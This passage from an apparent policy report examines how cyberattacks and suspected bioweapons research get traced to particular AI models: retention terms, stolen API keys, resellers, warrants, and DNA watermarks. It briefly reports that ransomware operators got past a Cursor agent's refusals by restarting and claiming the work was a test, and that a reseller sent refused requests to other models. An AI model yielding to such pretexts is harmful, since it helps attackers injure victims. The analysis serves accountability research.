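Martin observed that Anthropic's September 2026 report gave no broader figures for the misuse it was detecting. Anthropic had chosen its most notable and novel cases, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". Readers therefore can't work out what share of cases it publishes. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied don't provide the total, because they were only some of the accounts Anthropic had banned, and one attacker may have had several. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had "disrupted and reported" more than 40 networks since February 2024, a count that would also exclude any network it disrupted but did not report.

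If Anthropic had kept quiet about GTG-20006, the public would still have had Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks, which gave a method and a suspected culprit. No reader would have noticed that it didn't name an AI model, because most reports on hacking don't. If Anthropic had also kept quiet about the 2025 extortion, the victims would have gone on believing that the criminal who robbed them had worked without AI. The espionage campaign would have been a little harder to keep quiet, because Anthropic had notified the authorities and some of the targets, and any of them could have told a journalist.

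David Agranovich works on security at Google and formerly led Meta's team against such operations. When the 2026 report came out, Agranovich expected headlines to blame Claude without mentioning that "the only reason we know" was Anthropic's own investigation, and predicted that companies would stop sharing such cases unless somebody rewarded or required it. If a developer never publishes a case, the public can't tell whether it has few attackers among its users, is bad at finding them, or prefers not to talk about them.

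Researchers can use recovered logs to estimate roughly how much a developer leaves out. If they found the logs of 20 attackers who used one company's models, and the company had already described two of them in its reports, that would suggest it publishes about a tenth of such cases. The comparison works only if outsiders can recognise an attacker whom the developer has described under a code name, which usually requires indicators of compromise. Careless attackers would also distort the comparison, as they would the estimate of unseen cases.

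A low share of published cases would not prove that the company was protecting its reputation. Police may ask it to wait, an investigation may still be going on, and many cases are not interesting enough to publish. But a developer has the most to lose by publishing cases in which its model clearly mattered, people suffered badly and an obvious safeguard was missing, and the figures now available don't indicate how many of those there are.

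## When access runs through resellers, stolen accounts or several models

A developer's records show which account sent a request, but the account may not belong to the attacker. Suppose the intruders at the freight company used a coding tool that reaches Arden's model through a cloud platform. The intruders' laptop holds the conversations. The toolmaker knows which user sent each request and may have that user's payment card details. The cloud company knows that the toolmaker sent the request and may hold the text. Arden may know only that one of the cloud company's customers used its model. An investigator who starts with Arden therefore has to get each company to look up its customer before any of them deletes the record.

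A developer's access to prompts and answers depends on the cloud company. Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its cloud to share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. In Microsoft Q&A's *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (2025), a Microsoft employee said that Microsoft kept prompts to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not see them. Under those terms, OpenAI could search its own records and truthfully report finding nothing while Microsoft still had the conversation.

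### Stolen keys and dishonest resellers

An API key is a code that software sends with each request to show which customer should pay. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a criminal trade in stolen keys, many of which end up with resellers. An attacker with a stolen key uses the model for free, and the developer's records list that use under the key's owner.

Some of the attackers in the report were probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it. They took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one key for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed another company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Tracing the attack on the retailer through Anthropic's records would have led first to an earlier victim.

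A stolen key hides the attacker's identity but not the model's, so the investigator could be sure that Claude had taken part. It would be harder to establish what Claude did if the key's owner had zero data retention. The owner might still help by noticing an unexpected bill or finding evidence of the theft that leads back to the thieves.

Another attacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic must eventually have told the two apart, since it describes the attacker's work in detail. But its report covers only cases it detected, so we can't tell from it how often stolen keys hide an attacker.

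A dishonest reseller can also hide which model its customers are using. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. If one of those customers had carried out an attack, their saved sessions could have listed Claude as the model throughout, and investigators who recovered them might have blamed Anthropic. An innocent customer's stolen login could also have appeared in Anthropic's records of someone else's attack.

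Honest resellers cause a milder problem. If thousands of people share one account, the developer may not be able to tell whether two suspicious requests came from the same person, unless the reseller labels each user. Closing the account would also cut off everyone else, so the developer needs the reseller's help to remove only the attacker.

### How long each company keeps the text

The table compares the main terms in late 2026, except for the figure for the API to Gemini, Google's family of models. That figure comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring* and dates from February.

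| Service | How long the company normally keeps the text | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if flagged; not at all under zero data retention |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos | 30 days | Longer if under investigation; temporary zero retention for some customers using Fable |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Some features keep conversations until the customer deletes them; approved customers can have zero retention |
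| Gemini API | 55 days | |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google logs prompts only if its systems flag them, then keeps them for up to 90 days | Exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement by default |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's recent GPT models, on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Zero retention if the model's developer approves |
| Gemini app | 18 months | 72 hours if the user turns off the activity setting; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |

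These periods are short compared with the time it takes to investigate an attack. The first recovered session between the Aur0ra ransomware group and Cursor's agent took place on 8 April 2026. An ordinary 30-day record of it would have expired on 8 May, while the attacks were continuing. By the time Gambit and CloudSEK published their findings on 27 August, a 30-day record of the last session would have been gone for about two months. Anthropic could have kept flagged text for longer, but only if its arrangement with Cursor allowed it to keep any text.

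The longest period in the table applies to Gemini chats that people have reviewed, but Google separates these chats from the user's account. After two years, a chat might therefore show what somebody asked but not who they were.

Anthropic's strictest retention rule does not cover the models that attackers have mostly used. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day minimum only to versions of Fable and Mythos, and eligible customers can still have zero data retention on all other Claude models. Every cyberattack in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, so the rule would not have preserved any conversations from those attacks. It still makes sense as a precaution, since a more capable model could do more damage, and Fable's stricter safeguards may partly explain the lack of known cyberattacks using it.

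### Open-weight models and the limits of elimination

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no reseller, cloud platform or developer has a record of the conversation. If the attacker rents computers, the rental company has a record, but it may show only that somebody rented powerful chips for a week. Unless investigators recover the attacker's own files, they have to rely on the style of the code to identify the model.

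Investigators could also ask the commercial developers to search their records and, if none finds anything, conclude that the model was probably open-weight. How much this proves depends on how good the searches are. Suppose investigators initially think a commercial model and an open-weight one are equally likely. If the searches have a 60% chance of finding an attacker who used a commercial model, finding nothing raises the probability of an open-weight model from 50% to 71%. If the developers have already deleted most of the data and the chance is only 20%, the probability rises to just 56%.

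Even if investigators identified an open-weight model, its developer could reasonably reply that it had no way to monitor the attacker or close an account. Critics could answer that the developer gave up those safeguards by releasing the model. Both points are correct, and the disagreement is about whether the developer should have released it.

### Who gets the headlines

In the Aur0ra case, Gambit identified the model precisely, but the headlines mostly blamed others. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* gives the model name in the logs as "claude-4.5-sonnet-thinking". Of eight headlines that named Cursor, four also named its owner, SpaceX, and none named Anthropic, the model's developer. This is not a random sample, because it leaves out any headlines that mentioned only Claude. Still, when these outlets named a larger company behind the tool, they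 chose its owner over the model's developer.

The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) named only the tool, as did Infosecurity Magazine. BNN Bloomberg's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026), a Reuters story, appeared under a photograph of the SpaceX logo. Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026) also mentioned Elon Musk in its full headline. The complete Reuters story, which Claims Journal (2026) reprinted, named the agent's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only after the list of victims and several quotations from the logs. eSecurity Planet's article mentioned neither Claude nor Anthropic.

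SpaceX had little to do with these attacks, because it completed its purchase of Cursor in August, about three months after the last recovered session. Its name may have attracted more readers, and investors had a reason to look for it because its shares were publicly traded and Anthropic's were not. Benzinga's *SpaceX's Cursor AI Helped 'Russian-Speaking' Hackers Breach More Than 20 Companies* (2026) was written for investors. The number in its headline is also misleading, because CloudSEK counted more than 20 victims but didn't determine how many of them the hackers had used AI to attack.

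Misattribution can persist in incident databases after the news coverage ends. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, identifies the AI system as Cursor. A researcher who used such entries to compare developers could count the case against SpaceX and miss Anthropic.

Cursor and Anthropic both had a chance to stop the hackers. The agent refused a few requests, but the hackers usually got around the refusals by starting again and insisting that the work was a test. Anthropic had trained the model that then complied, while Cursor ran the service and was probably better placed to notice a user repeatedly restarting after refusals. Neither company commented to Reuters, nor did SpaceX, so the public had no account of what Cursor or Anthropic had detected.

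The coverage was different in November 2025, when Anthropic itself announced that Chinese spies had used its own coding tool. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* named the developer in the headline. Fortune (2025) also named Anthropic, but as the company that had disrupted the attack. The two cases differ in how they became known as well as in the tool. Anthropic announced this one and outsiders discovered the other, so the comparison doesn't show that a toolmaker always takes the blame instead of the developer.

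If toolmakers often take the blame, a developer that sells mainly through them has less to fear from misuse. A toolmaker tired of bad headlines could still put pressure on the developer by demanding better safeguards or switching to another developer's model, though it would presumably weigh that against how well each model writes code.

### Dividing the blame among several models

Attackers increasingly use more than one model. The Mexican government breach involved Claude and GPT-4.1, and one group that CrowdStrike described used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an attacker uses Claude to break into a company, an OpenAI model to sort the stolen files and DeepSeek for requests that the other two refused, there is no obvious common unit for measuring their contributions. In the Mexican case, Gambit counted commands from Claude Code and reports from GPT-4.1, which can't be compared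 directly.

It would be more informative to estimate how much of the damage would have been avoided without each model, although these shares may not add up to the total. Suppose the attack used three models and did $3 million of damage. If any one of them could have done all the work, each developer can truthfully say that the damage would have been the same without its model, and the shares add up to zero. If the attack needed all three, removing any one would have prevented the whole $3 million, and the shares add up to $9 million.

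Economists use the *Shapley value* for such cases. It is calculated by adding the models one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the damage each model adds. The first model added accounts for the whole $3 million if any one model is enough for the attack, and the last does if the attack needs all three. Each model is first in a third of the orders and last in a third, so each developer's share is $1 million in both cases.

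The shares in that division add up to the total, but they don't reflect how careful each developer was. A developer whose model refused most of the attacker's requests would get the same share as one whose model refused nothing. It would be fairer to judge each company by what it could reasonably have prevented, but that would require seeing the refusals as well as the answers.

The evidence is likely to be uneven across developers. Anthropic and OpenAI might have records of this attack, including the requests their models refused. If the attacker ran DeepSeek privately, only the attacker would have a record of the worst requests made to it. The public might then hear only about the two developers whose models had refused those requests.

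### Do fewer records protect a developer?

A developer can end up with a better reputation by keeping fewer records. Suppose two developers' models each helped in 100 attacks. The first developer keeps records, and the public learns of its model's role in ten attacks. The second keeps almost none, and the public learns of two. The second looks five times safer although the harm was the same, and it might lose fewer customers despite being worse at finding attackers.

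However, records can also protect a developer. If GTG-50021's customers had blamed Claude for something another model wrote, Anthropic could have searched for the supposed requests and shown that it never received them. Records also help a developer stop an attacker before the damage becomes serious. A developer that deletes everything loses both advantages, so the incentive to keep less is strongest for one that thinks its model is often misused and doesn't expect to catch much of the misuse.

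Customers have good reasons to want short retention. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including some of the largest American banks, while designing its customer-held logs. Many said that if Anthropic held their data, they would have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts. Some work under rules about who may read legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's 30-day rule had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of its models. Thirty days is still the default despite that headline, and Anthropic offers zero retention only to eligible customers while it introduces the new system.

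This history suggests that developers keep records only briefly because of privacy more than fear of blame. Customers asked for short retention, and Anthropic risked losing business by insisting on longer records. But short retention affects an investigation the same way whatever the motive. Under the system OpenAI previewed in August 2026, an investigation depends on whether the customer is willing to share the text. A company whose key had been stolen would probably agree, but a reseller that had ignored warnings about its own users might not.

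Anthropic's new system has a similar drawback but could be better at catching stolen keys. It looks for signs of stolen logins, and the customer's staff can recognise activity that isn't theirs and cancel the key within hours. But a bank may prefer not to announce that criminals used its account to attack somebody else, to protect its own reputation.

Developers could preserve some evidence without keeping what customers wrote. For each conversation, they could store the account, the time, the model version and a hash made with a secret key. Nobody could read the conversation from the hash, but if investigators later recovered a log, the developer could hash it with the same key and check for a match. A match would confirm that the conversation had taken place with that model. A failed match would be weaker evidence, because a genuine log that was incomplete would also fail. The method would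 not help if nobody found the attack's logs.

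## Whether a biological attack could be traced to a model

After a biological attack, investigators may have only sick people and samples of whatever made them ill. After a cyberattack, by contrast, the company usually has server logs to examine, and a hacker who used AI may have left a transcript on a computer. To trace a biological attack to an AI model, investigators would have to establish whether somebody caused the outbreak deliberately, who did it, whether that person used AI, and if so, which model.

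Laboratory science can help answer the first two questions but is of little use for the others. A chatbot's advice leaves no trace in the organism, so a bacterium grown with that advice would look the same as one grown with advice from a textbook or a colleague. The exception is software that designs the biological material itself. A *genomic language model* writes DNA much as a chatbot writes English, one short piece at a time, and a laboratory can then make the DNA. The developer could hide a watermark in the sequence, and an organism that carried the sequence would also carry the watermark.

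### What science established about the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the United States. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested. The case began as a public health investigation, and the FBI took over when officials suspected a deliberate act and found the letters.

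The letters made it obvious that the attack was deliberate, but another attacker might not send any. Anthropic points out that the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates in nature would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Signs of genetic engineering would show that people had altered the organism, but it might still have escaped from a laboratory by accident. The absence of such signs would not rule out an attack, since the anthrax in the letters had not been engineered either.

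Finding the culprit took much longer. Scientists identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. Laboratories around the world had since shared the strain, so the FBI collected samples from them and looked for four genetic mutations that scientists had found in the bacteria from the letters. The search led to a flask at an army research institute in Maryland. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, having concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the institute, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so the case never went to trial.

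The National Research Council found that the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but some of the same mutations could have arisen independently in another batch. The comparison samples were also imperfect because the FBI's instructions were not precise enough to ensure that all laboratories prepared them the same way. Alice Gast, who chaired the review, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", as quoted by Arab News. The FBI replied that science alone rarely solves cases.

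Investigators would have better tools today. David Relman, the review's vice chair, said in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) that newer DNA sequencing could have strengthened or weakened the link to the flask. But even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, and more than one person might have had access to it.

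The review panel in the anthrax case found no scientific basis for estimating how skilled the culprit was, or whether the spores had taken a few days or several months to prepare. This matters for AI because an investigator might hope to detect a model's help by noticing that an amateur had done an expert's work. The anthrax powder did not show whether the work needed an expert, so it would have been even less useful for measuring how much a model had helped.

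If the culprit had used a chatbot, the evidence would probably have come from ordinary police work. The FBI spent 600,000 working hours on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses, reviewed 26,000 emails and analysed about four terabytes of computer memory. A similar search today could turn up conversations with a chatbot if investigators already had the right suspect and the suspect had not deleted them. A developer following today's usual 30-day retention limit would have deleted its own copy years before the FBI settled on a culprit.

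### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

Investigators have more evidence if somebody engineered the organism. Genetic engineers can often achieve the same result in several ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and resources. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls the combination of these choices a "methodological signature". Like a programmer's style, this signature might identify the person responsible, although no single choice would.

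Researchers have tested this on *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. Addgene, a repository that shares plasmids, records which laboratory deposited each one, and these records provide the labels needed to train a classifier. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on the collection. Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, achieved higher accuracy, and a public competition later that year raised it further. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) report the competition's results in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*.

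| Work | Engineered sequences | Possible sources | First guess correct | Correct source in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 42,364 | 2,230 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 81,834 | 1,314 | 70% | 85% |
| Crook and colleagues: winning entry | 81,833 | 1,314 | 81.9% | 94.9% |

The top-ten figure may be more useful to an investigator than the first guess, because police can visit ten laboratories. Ruling a laboratory out is harder, because the winning entry had to list 299 laboratories to have a 99% chance of including the right one. Combining the four prizewinning entries reduced this to 177.

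Like the classifiers that identify a model from its code, these can identify only sources in their training data. The plasmids came from 3,751 laboratories, but most had deposited fewer than ten, which is too few to learn from. The researchers grouped these laboratories into a single category, "Unknown Engineered", leaving 1,313 that the classifier could name. The classifier would at best assign an attacker who had never deposited a plasmid to the unknown category, and at worst name an innocent laboratory that used similar methods.

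Crook and colleagues warn that the cases investigators would face differ greatly from this tidy database. They also found that most of the winning entries gave poor estimates of their own reliability. An investigator could use the order of the names but could not treat the percentages as real probabilities, so it would be difficult to weigh a match against other evidence.

None of this identifies an AI model. The collection contained only plasmids deposited by July 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, and each was labelled with the laboratory it came from. If scientists now leave more design choices to AI, their work may become harder to trace, because laboratories that rely on the same model could start to produce similar designs. A classifier might then learn to recognise patterns typical of the model's designs, as classifiers of code do. But it would need examples whose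 designer was known, and it would recognise only design choices that appear in the DNA.

### Watermarks in designed DNA and proteins

A watermark is a more direct way to recognise a designed sequence. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) added a watermark designed for chatbots' text to two genomic language models, Carbon and GENERator-v2. The models write DNA six letters, or *bases*, at a time, and the watermark favours some six-letter pieces as a text watermark favours some tokens.

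The test is harder with DNA than with English because DNA has no spaces. An investigator would not know where the model's part began, how to divide it into groups of six bases or in which direction to read it. The researchers had their software try every starting point in both directions, with four lengths of sequence, which took 16,136 tests for a sequence of 3,456 bases. With so many tests, some would match by chance, so the software reports a mark only when the evidence is strong enough to allow for the number of tests.

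The software found the mark in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and wrongly reported a mark in 0.1% to 0.2% of unmarked sequences. The typical mark was also far stronger than necessary. It scored almost 800 on a scale where each extra point means that a result is ten times less likely to be due to chance, and the software required a score of only about 6. Investigators could therefore try the keys of many developers. This would produce more false alarms, but hardly any would be as strong as a real, unedited mark.

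The mark also survived moderate damage. When the researchers made random edits at a rate of two per 100 bases, the software missed only one marked sequence in the whole experiment. At ten per 100, it missed at least 80% of them. The researchers did not test whether an attacker who knew about the mark could remove it. They also did not measure the shortest marked sequence the software could recognise, or test whether marked DNA works as well as unmarked DNA in a living cell.

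Other groups have tried different kinds of watermark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Language of Life*, describe two, one of which passes from the DNA into the protein that a cell makes from it. Both scored above 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed marks and false alarms. *MARCO* (2026) proposes a watermark for models that design proteins. This mark must not alter the protein's shape, because the protein's function depends on it.

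If an attacker's material contained such a mark, investigators would learn that a model had designed part of it, and they could use the key to identify the model. That would be better evidence than any victim of a cyberattack has had from the attack itself. But the mark would identify only the specialised design tool, even if a chatbot had recommended the tool, explained how to use it or operated it as an agent. The public might then blame the tool's developers, perhaps a small university team, for an attack to which the chatbot had contributed more.

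The sequence also has to contain a watermark. Provatas and colleagues added theirs for the experiment, but anyone can download GENERator-v2 and run it without one. The researchers also mention a proposal to keep records of synthetic genes and their manufacture in repositories that investigators would search only in an emergency. Such records could be more useful than a watermark for finding the person responsible, since somebody must order or make the DNA. Once investigators had a name, they could search that person's computer for chatbot conversations.

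### Two cases in which suspects had used a chatbot

Searches of this kind have already linked chatbots to people accused of plots or threats involving toxins. Neither of the following two cases involved a successful poisoning, and the evidence of AI use did not come from a toxin in either case.

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men over an alleged plot to poison people with ricin on behalf of Islamic State. Indago (2025), a security assessment of the case, reports that the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to look up materials and where to get them. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, repeats the claim as an early example of a plotter consulting AI, but relies on Indago's assessment, so the two are not independent sources.

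It is unclear how far the plot had progressed. Soon after the arrests, ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that police were still testing the substance's purity and did not know how the men intended to use it. According to Alexe, investigators concluded that the doctor had not yet isolated ricin. India's National Investigation Agency charged all three men in May 2026. A summary of the charges in News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) describes a conspiracy directed by handlers abroad and does not mention AI.

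Even if the doctor used ChatGPT, its contribution would be hard to establish. He had medical training and, according to Indago, was following detailed instructions from a handler. A court could convict all three men without deciding whether the doctor had learned anything from ChatGPT that he had not learned from the handler or search engines. People also attempted such plots long before chatbots existed. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. A plotter's use of a chatbot is therefore not evidence that the plot depended on it.

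In the other case, a man from New Albany, Ohio, pleaded guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had sent nearly 50 letters containing a white powder that he sometimes called ricin. Hoodline (2026) reports that investigators identified him from post office security cameras, which recorded the car and led them to its number plate. When they searched his devices, they found that he had discussed the threats with an AI chatbot and asked what sentence he might face and what federal prison was like.

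The court filings, as Hoodline describes them, don't show that AI helped with the powder. But a headline could truthfully say that a man who mailed fake poison had used AI, and many readers would assume that it had helped. The case also followed the usual order, in which investigators found a person by ordinary means, then the devices, and only then the chatbot, so nobody would have had a reason to ask about AI if the cameras had missed the car.

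### Anthropic's five biological cases

A developer can start with a conversation rather than an attack, because it may see someone discussing dangerous research before any harm occurs. Anthropic described five such cases in September 2026, and believed it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons. It did not connect any of the cases to an attack or an outbreak.

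| Who was using Claude | How the case came to light | Model | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists with links to civilian and military institutions, through an unauthorised platform | An automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application | Not stated | Blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped to edit related research documents |
| A researcher studying bird flu | Anthropic found the account in May 2026 but does not explain how | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
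| A customer of a reseller, applying for a grant for a state-linked laboratory | Not explained, though the reseller's logins shared infrastructure with accounts Anthropic had already banned | Claude Opus 5 | Did not block the application, which Claude drafted in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme on venoms | Not explained | Not stated | Let most of the work through |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Not explained | Not stated | Let most of the work through |

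Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions. It said it was also withholding the specific biological agents, although it named several viruses or groups of viruses. It described the people involved as working scientists and did not assert that any of them intended harm. Much of the research could have led to vaccines or medicines, and the venom programme's stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants.

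Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic's Jacob Klein was more cautious, telling the newspaper the situation was "incredibly nuanced". The published evidence does not establish that anyone was developing a weapon, though Weber may have had reasons for his view that the public cannot see.

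The researchers hid their locations, but Anthropic does not offer Claude in those places, so anyone there would have had to do this to use it for any purpose. It is more suspicious that the first grant application described the applicants as civilians but planned the work for a military institute, and that the researcher in the national programme told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports. But governments also keep defensive research secret, so these details do not prove that the work was offensive. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

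Anthropic's estimate of uplift was modest in the one case where it published a clear judgement. It described Claude's help to the bird flu researcher as mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study design, and said that its stronger models could have contributed much more. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic didn't publish the conversations. A developer has an interest in describing its model's contribution as clerical, although Anthropic also volunteered that Opus 5 had drafted a whole application, including its central hypothesis.

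The report probably did little damage to Anthropic's reputation. The New York Times credited the company in its headline with blocking the work, and Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, credited it with catching the scientists. Both headlines were generous, because the safeguards let most of the work through in three of the five cases. Engadget also went further than Anthropic by calling the work weapon research. Headlines may present a developer that announces its own cases as the company that stopped them, as with the 2025 espionage campaign.

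### Linking one of these cases to a later outbreak

If a virus escaped from one of these laboratories a few years from now, or somebody released it, outside scientists could read its genetic sequence within days and perhaps see that people had altered it. They could compare it with published sequences, but a secret programme would not have published its own. Anthropic's report would be of little help, because it does not identify a laboratory or country to investigate. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for the hotel Wi-Fi hackers but nothing comparable for the biological cases, since that might have exposed scientists who had done nothing wrong.

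Anthropic might be able to link an attack to Claude. If a researcher had discussed particular genetic changes with Claude and the same combination later appeared in an outbreak, the match could be as convincing as the stolen login details that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. But someone would have to think of asking Anthropic, which would need to have kept the conversations for longer than its normal limits. It may never have had the full text, because the platform used by the virologists relied on a service with zero data retention.

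The platform also sent requests to other developers' models when Claude was likely to refuse them. An investigator with all of Anthropic's records might therefore find only the harmless part of the work, while another company held the rest or had already deleted it. In this incident, Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected developers and with government authorities, so a government could link an outbreak to the incident and decide not to say so publicly, as often happens with cyberattacks.

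Outsiders are more likely to make a false connection. Bird flu viruses circulate widely in wild birds and poultry, and sometimes infect mammals. If one began to spread among people, some journalists would remember that a researcher had used Claude to study how such viruses adapt to mammals. Even if the outbreak were natural, Anthropic would find it hard to show that Claude played no part without identifying the laboratory and releasing the conversations. A developer that had found a similar case and not disclosed it would face no such suspicion.

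Anthropic could reduce this risk by giving the withheld details to a trusted independent body, with instructions to open them only after a suspicious outbreak. Scientists could then compare the researchers' plans with the virus. A match would justify investigating the laboratory. A clear mismatch would give the researchers and Anthropic only a partial defence, because the laboratory might have changed its plans after it stopped using Claude.

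## Forcing records into the open

A developer that says nothing about an attack can still lose control of the evidence. Police may get a warrant, someone may sue, an employee may talk to a journalist, and a few recent laws require developers to report the worst incidents. Most of these routes reveal the records only to a small group of detectives, lawyers or officials, who are often not allowed to disclose them.

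| Route | Who sees the records | How soon | Does the public learn the model's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police warrant | Investigators, later perhaps a court | Days or weeks, once investigators know which company to ask | Only if it appears in a public court document or a police statement |
| Emergency request | Investigators | Possibly within hours | Seldom |
| Order or request to preserve data | Nobody, until a further demand | At once, for data that still exist | No |
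| Evidence in a civil suit | The other side's lawyers and experts | Months or years | Only if it comes up in open court or a public filing |
| Leak | A journalist, then everybody | Unpredictable | Usually |
| Compulsory incident report | A government office | Between one and 15 days after discovery, depending on the law | No |

### Warrants and emergency requests

The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data became public in October 2025. An undercover agent had been messaging the unidentified administrator of several websites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and described some prompts and the answers. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that investigators copied these into a warrant application and asked for details of whoever had entered the prompts. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet,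 whose contents are not public.

The same method could work after a cyberattack. If investigators had a few of the attacker's prompts, perhaps from a message to an accomplice, a developer could use them to find the account without knowing the attacker's name. In the earlier case, though, the administrator had told the agent which chatbot to ask about. After an ordinary cyberattack, the police would first have to work out which developer to approach, or persuade a judge that several developers probably held evidence.

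The public heard about ChatGPT's part in that investigation only because the court unsealed the warrant and a Forbes journalist reported it. The FBI has also obtained a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. That warrant was still sealed in March 2026, when *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) discussed it. There may be other sealed warrants that nobody outside the investigations knows about.

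Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, argues that prompts and answers count as the contents of communications under the federal Stored Communications Act, so the government needs a warrant to read them. OpenAI's policy for government requests follows that rule. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for a name, email address or payment details. Either way, the request must identify the account unambiguously. OpenAI tells users about a request before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Police who don't want to alert an attacker therefore have good reason to seek a secrecy order, which also keeps the public from hearing about the request.

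Governments still seem to rarely use these powers, judging by the developers' own counts. The table shows in brackets how many requests led to disclosure, where the company has published that figure.

| Developer and period | Requests for content | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
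| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

OpenAI received 71 requests of all kinds in the second half of 2024. The figures in its *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026 add up to 794. OpenAI doesn't publish how many concerned hacking or violence.

Anthropic reports that the two government requests for content it received covered eight accounts. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned in a single year. Even if governments had kept up the same rate all year, and every account they asked about had belonged to a hacker, they would have read the conversations of about 2% of the banned users. This estimate excludes what Anthropic volunteered to the authorities, as well as demands from the intelligence services, which matter most when the attackers work for a state. US law lets companies publish the number of those demands only as a range, and OpenAI reports between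 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025.

Emergency requests need no court order, but they must involve a danger of death or serious injury, and OpenAI requires an explanation of how the data would help avert it. An attack in progress on a hospital might qualify, but the theft of a freight company's contracts wouldn't. The developer can also refuse, and OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the ten cases in late 2025.

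### Saving records before they expire

A warrant takes time to prepare, and API requests are usually stored for at most 30 days. US investigators can use a *preservation request* to tell a company to keep an account's data while they obtain a warrant. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days and then, if asked, for another 90. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts.

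Speed matters more here than legal power. In the freight company's case, the police seized the intruders' laptop after six weeks, and by then Arden had deleted its log. If the police had found the account on the twentieth day, a preservation request could have kept the conversations for another six months, though it could not have recovered anything Arden had already deleted.

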